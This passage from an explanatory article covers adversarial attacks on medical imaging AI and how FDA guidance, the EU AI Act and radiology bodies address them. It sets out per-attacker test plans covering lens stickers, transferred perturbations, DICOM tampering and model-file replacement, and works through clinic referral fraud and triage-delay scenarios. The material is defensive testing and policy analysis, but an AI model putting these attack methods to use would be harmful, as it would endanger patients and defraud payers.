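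The guidance mentions AI once, to include it among the products it covers, and never mentions adversarial examples. It recommends several kinds of security test but gives no pass mark. In fuzz testing, for example, testers feed the software malformed or unexpected data to see how it responds. In penetration testing, they look for weaknesses and try to exploit them. Neither would normally reveal a model's weakness to adversarial examples, because an adversarial example can be a valid file with ordinary pixel values.

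The FDA's advice on incoming data is more relevant to altered images. The agency advises manufacturers to assume an attacker controls the hospital's network and can alter, drop and replay data, and to make devices verify the integrity of everything they receive. An AI server that did this could reject a scan altered in the archive, if the scanner had signed it. The FDA also warns that an integrity check doesn't prove the data are valid. For instance, a photograph taken through a lens sticker would pass the check.

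The guidance treats some software updates too lightly for this purpose. It classes algorithm changes as unlikely to affect cybersecurity, and calls for less documentation of them, as long as the software's structure and connections stay the same. But Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues made a ResNet much more resistant to PGD by changing only its training, and a later round of ordinary training could remove that protection just as easily.

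The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices covers adversarial examples. Its cybersecurity section names model evasion, data poisoning and model theft as risks to address, according to a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker, *FDA Makes Draft Guidance Available on Lifecycle Management and Marketing Submission Recommendations*. *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists adversarial training, input verification and anomaly detection among the remedies the FDA recommends. The draft sets no minimum accuracy under attack and lets the manufacturer choose which attacks to test.

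Other parts of the draft cover ordinary variation. Manufacturers should test how a model performs under "reasonably foreseeable changes in input data" where the risk justifies it, and the FDA suggests that clinical validation might need at least three US sites in different regions. Manufacturers should also identify any pre-trained model they used and the data it was trained on. The FDA would then know which foundation model a product contains, even if the hospital did not.

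The FDA does not appear to have finalised the draft. It put the final version on its B-list for fiscal 2026, which is for guidance it will publish if resources allow. Taylor (2026) reported in October, in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, that AI guidance was among the agency's priorities for fiscal 2027.

The FDA may question manufacturers anyway. The law firm Hogan Lovells has noticed a "dramatic increase" in the agency's cybersecurity questions about AI products, though the firm's examples concern data management, poisoning and personal data. The FDA has also recognised a report from AAMI, a US standards body for medical technology, that describes 15 types of threat to machine learning devices, including adversarial evasion.

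### What EU law will require

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that use adversarial examples, which the Act describes as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The article does not specify a test or threshold.

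The wording fits an attack by a hacker better than one by a dishonest clinic. A clinic owner who puts a sticker on the clinic's camera is an authorised user, so the general duty may not cover that attack.

The duty does not apply to medical devices yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The rules for high-risk systems will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products, including medical devices, from 2 August 2028. The European Parliament says the delay allows time for standards to be ready. Those standards might eventually specify tests.

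Article 15 could also become less important for hospitals. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) describes a European Commission proposal that would make the EU's medical device rules the main framework for these products.

### What radiology organisations advise

In August 2025 the American College of Radiology (ACR) published cybersecurity guidelines jointly with SIIM, a professional society for imaging informatics. The guidelines warn that systems including AI can "create weak points", according to AuntMinnie's *White paper endorsed by ACR, SIIM stresses cybersecurity*. They also suggest that an outside AI or cloud service could become a single point of failure, as Hardner (2026) reports in *Mitigating Cyber Risk*.

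At the meeting, Reza Forghani warned that AI could affect how scanners reconstruct images, add or remove artefacts, and distract radiologists from the right diagnosis. Hospitals were also advised to check the contents of discs and USB drives rigorously before loading them. In Healthcare in Europe's account, the speakers' other advice was mostly about general security, such as access controls, staff training and contracts that let hospitals see vendors' logs. It did not include testing models on adversarial examples.

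In May 2026 the ACR approved a separate practice parameter on imaging AI, also developed with SIIM. It recommends that organisations keep an inventory of their AI tools, test them locally before use and monitor them for drift and safety risks, according to *American College of Radiology issues AI practice parameters* (2026). Local tests on ordinary scans can reveal distribution shift but not vulnerability to attack. The inventory could be more useful for security, because it would help a hospital check whether a newly published attack affects any of its products.

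### A test plan for each attacker

Without an official test, developers and hospitals have to work one out from the threat model. The plan below groups attackers by what they can change:

| Attacker | Access | Test to run | Measure to report | Control that removes the access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | The scene, or photographs taken at home | Photograph marks, stickers and faint text with ordinary phones | Share of correct answers that become wrong, in each direction | Staff take the photographs |
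| Clinician or clinic owner | Camera, settings, files before submission, and results | Swap images, put patterns on the real lens, vary the settings and try a limited number of queries | Errors in the direction that pays, by number of queries | A sealed camera that sends images straight to the model |
| Outside clinic or trial sponsor | Pixels and DICOM tags of the files it sends | Import files with hidden text, image-scaling attacks and transferred perturbations | Share of files misread, and share rejected on import | Direct transfer from the scanner, with signatures |
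| Network intruder without the weights | Images in storage or in transit | Penetration test, then transferred and universal perturbations saved as DICOM files | Share of altered files that reach the model, and the errors and delays they cause | Encrypted links, signatures and separately stored hashes |
| Employee or thief with the weights | The weights, plus a way to alter images | Adaptive white-box attack on the whole product | Robust accuracy at several budgets | Restricted access to the weights, unless they are already public |
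| Vendor, or intruder on the AI server | Tensor, model files and results | Try to replace a model file or a result | Whether anyone notices, and how soon | Few logins, and model files signed by someone outside the server |

Each test should begin at the point where the attacker has access. If an attacker can edit only a DICOM file, testers should save the perturbed image as a DICOM file and let the product round, window and resize it as usual. They should account for those steps when they calculate the perturbation, since a real attacker might know them.

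Testers also need to separate the effect of the attack from the product's ordinary mistakes. They should count only images that the product read correctly before the attack and include a control, such as random pixel changes of the same size or a sticker with random dots. Otherwise, an inaccurate product could appear easy to attack.

The number of images limits how reassuring a good result can be. If an attack fails on all n images in a representative test, its true success rate could still be as high as r, with 95% confidence:

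r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If an attack fails on all 300 images tested, it might still work on as many as 1% of images. Testers would need about 3,000 failures without a success to lower that limit to 0.1%, and the result would apply only to the attack they tried.

The FDA's advice on penetration tests would also suit adversarial tests. The FDA asks manufacturers to describe the testers' expertise and independence from the developers, the scope and length of the test, the methods and the findings. If outsiders do the testing, the manufacturer should submit the testers' original report. Independent testers would have less reason than the developers to choose a weak attack.

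### Case one: a retinal screening device

Suppose a clinic uses a device that detects diabetic eye disease without a clinician, and the clinic earns a fee for every patient the device refers. The most likely attacker is the clinic, which would want false positives. It controls the camera and sees every result.

Testers should start with the simplest frauds. A clinic could photograph one diseased eye repeatedly and submit the pictures under different patients' names. If the device refers anyone whose photograph it can't read, the clinic could take blurred pictures. The test should check whether the device detects the same retina under two names, and whether anyone investigates a sudden rise in unreadable images.

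Testers should next try patterns on the camera lens. They could design the patterns on a public model such as RETFound, then photograph volunteers or artificial eyes with the real camera. They should count missed disease as well as false referrals, because a pattern meant to cause referrals might also hide disease in some patients. Since no clinician corrects the device's answer, they should measure the device's own error rate.

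Testing the clinic's network and image signatures is a lower priority, since neither would stop the camera's owner.

An audit of referral totals would catch a clinic that added many false referrals but could miss one that added only a few. If the device normally refers 10% of 2,000 patients a year, the total would usually vary by chance between about 173 and 227. An extra 100 referrals would stand out, but an extra 20 might not. Comparing referrals with the eye specialists' findings would help show whether a high total came from fraud or from sicker patients.

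The cheapest remedy is to pay the clinic the same fee whatever the device finds. This removes the clinic's motive for false referrals, though a patient might still want a particular result.

### Case two: a triage tool

Suppose a hospital uses AI to decide which chest X-rays its radiologists read first. The images come from the hospital's own machines, and nobody earns a fee from the ranking, so the main concern is an intruder who wants to disrupt care or harm a particular patient.

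The priority here is a penetration test of the router, the archive and the AI server. Testers should try to alter a scan, replace the model and directly change the reading order. If they can change the order, an intruder would not need an adversarial example to do so.

Testers should then try transferred and universal perturbations in stored X-rays, and measure the delay they cause. With the average waits that Baltruschat and colleagues simulated, an attack that made a random third of the collapsed lungs look normal would raise the average wait for a collapsed lung from 36 minutes to about an hour:

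⅔ × 36 + ⅓ × 114 = 62 minutes

Testers should report the longest wait as well as the average, because one patient could wait much longer than average. They should then repeat the test with a maximum-wait rule in place.

The hospital should also test whether radiologists overrule the tool when it wrongly labels an X-ray normal. Under the FDA's draft, tools that support a clinician may need studies of the clinician and tool working together, while autonomous devices may need more emphasis on the model's performance alone.

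A white-box test is less urgent for this hospital unless the product contains a public foundation model.

### Should regulators require adversarial tests?

Supporters of mandatory testing before approval can cite the FDA's reasoning. The agency considers it impossible to estimate the likelihood of a cybersecurity incident from past data, so it asks manufacturers to judge how easily someone could exploit a weakness. By that standard, the lack of recorded attacks on imaging models does not justify skipping the test. The FDA also expects weaknesses to become easier to exploit as a device ages and warns that they may be harder to fix once the device is on sale. In imaging AI, for example, a foundation model published after approval could give attackers a much better surrogate than any available when the vendor ran its tests.

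Adversarial tests also cover attackers network security can't stop, such as the owner of the retinal clinic. A vendor already has the model's weights, so a basic white-box test should be fairly cheap, although physical tests with real cameras would cost more.

Some would secure the network and the images first, because attacks on health care have already happened. The FBI recorded 460 ransomware attacks and 182 data breaches in US health care in 2025, according to Healthcare in Europe. Just investigating a major attack may take at least a week. Better network security would reduce the risk of ransomware, forged tumours and adversarial perturbations without making the diagnostic model less accurate.

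A required level of robust accuracy could harm patients by pushing vendors towards adversarial training, with its cost in ordinary accuracy. The smallest loss that Mouton and colleagues measured was about 2 percentage points. By the formula of Raff and colleagues, if a model is 95% accurate and all errors are equally serious, even that loss is worthwhile only if attackers target more than about 2.1% of images:

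p = z / A = 0.02 / 0.95 ≈ 0.021

That is about one image in 48, which is hard to believe for a hospital's own scans. A fixed test would also encourage vendors to prepare only for that test, or to pass it by masking gradients.

But vendors can't leave the whole problem to hospitals. Many hospitals have old scanners that can't encrypt or sign images, and the FDA tells manufacturers to assume that the network is hostile. Adversarial testing and network security also compete less for money than the dispute suggests, because vendors would pay for most of the testing and hospitals for most of the security.

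Regulators could require vendors to submit a threat model and test results without setting a pass mark. They could ask for more evidence on products that make decisions alone or trigger payments, because an adversarial example could do harm before anyone looked at the image. For a triage tool that reads a hospital's own scans, securing the network should come first.
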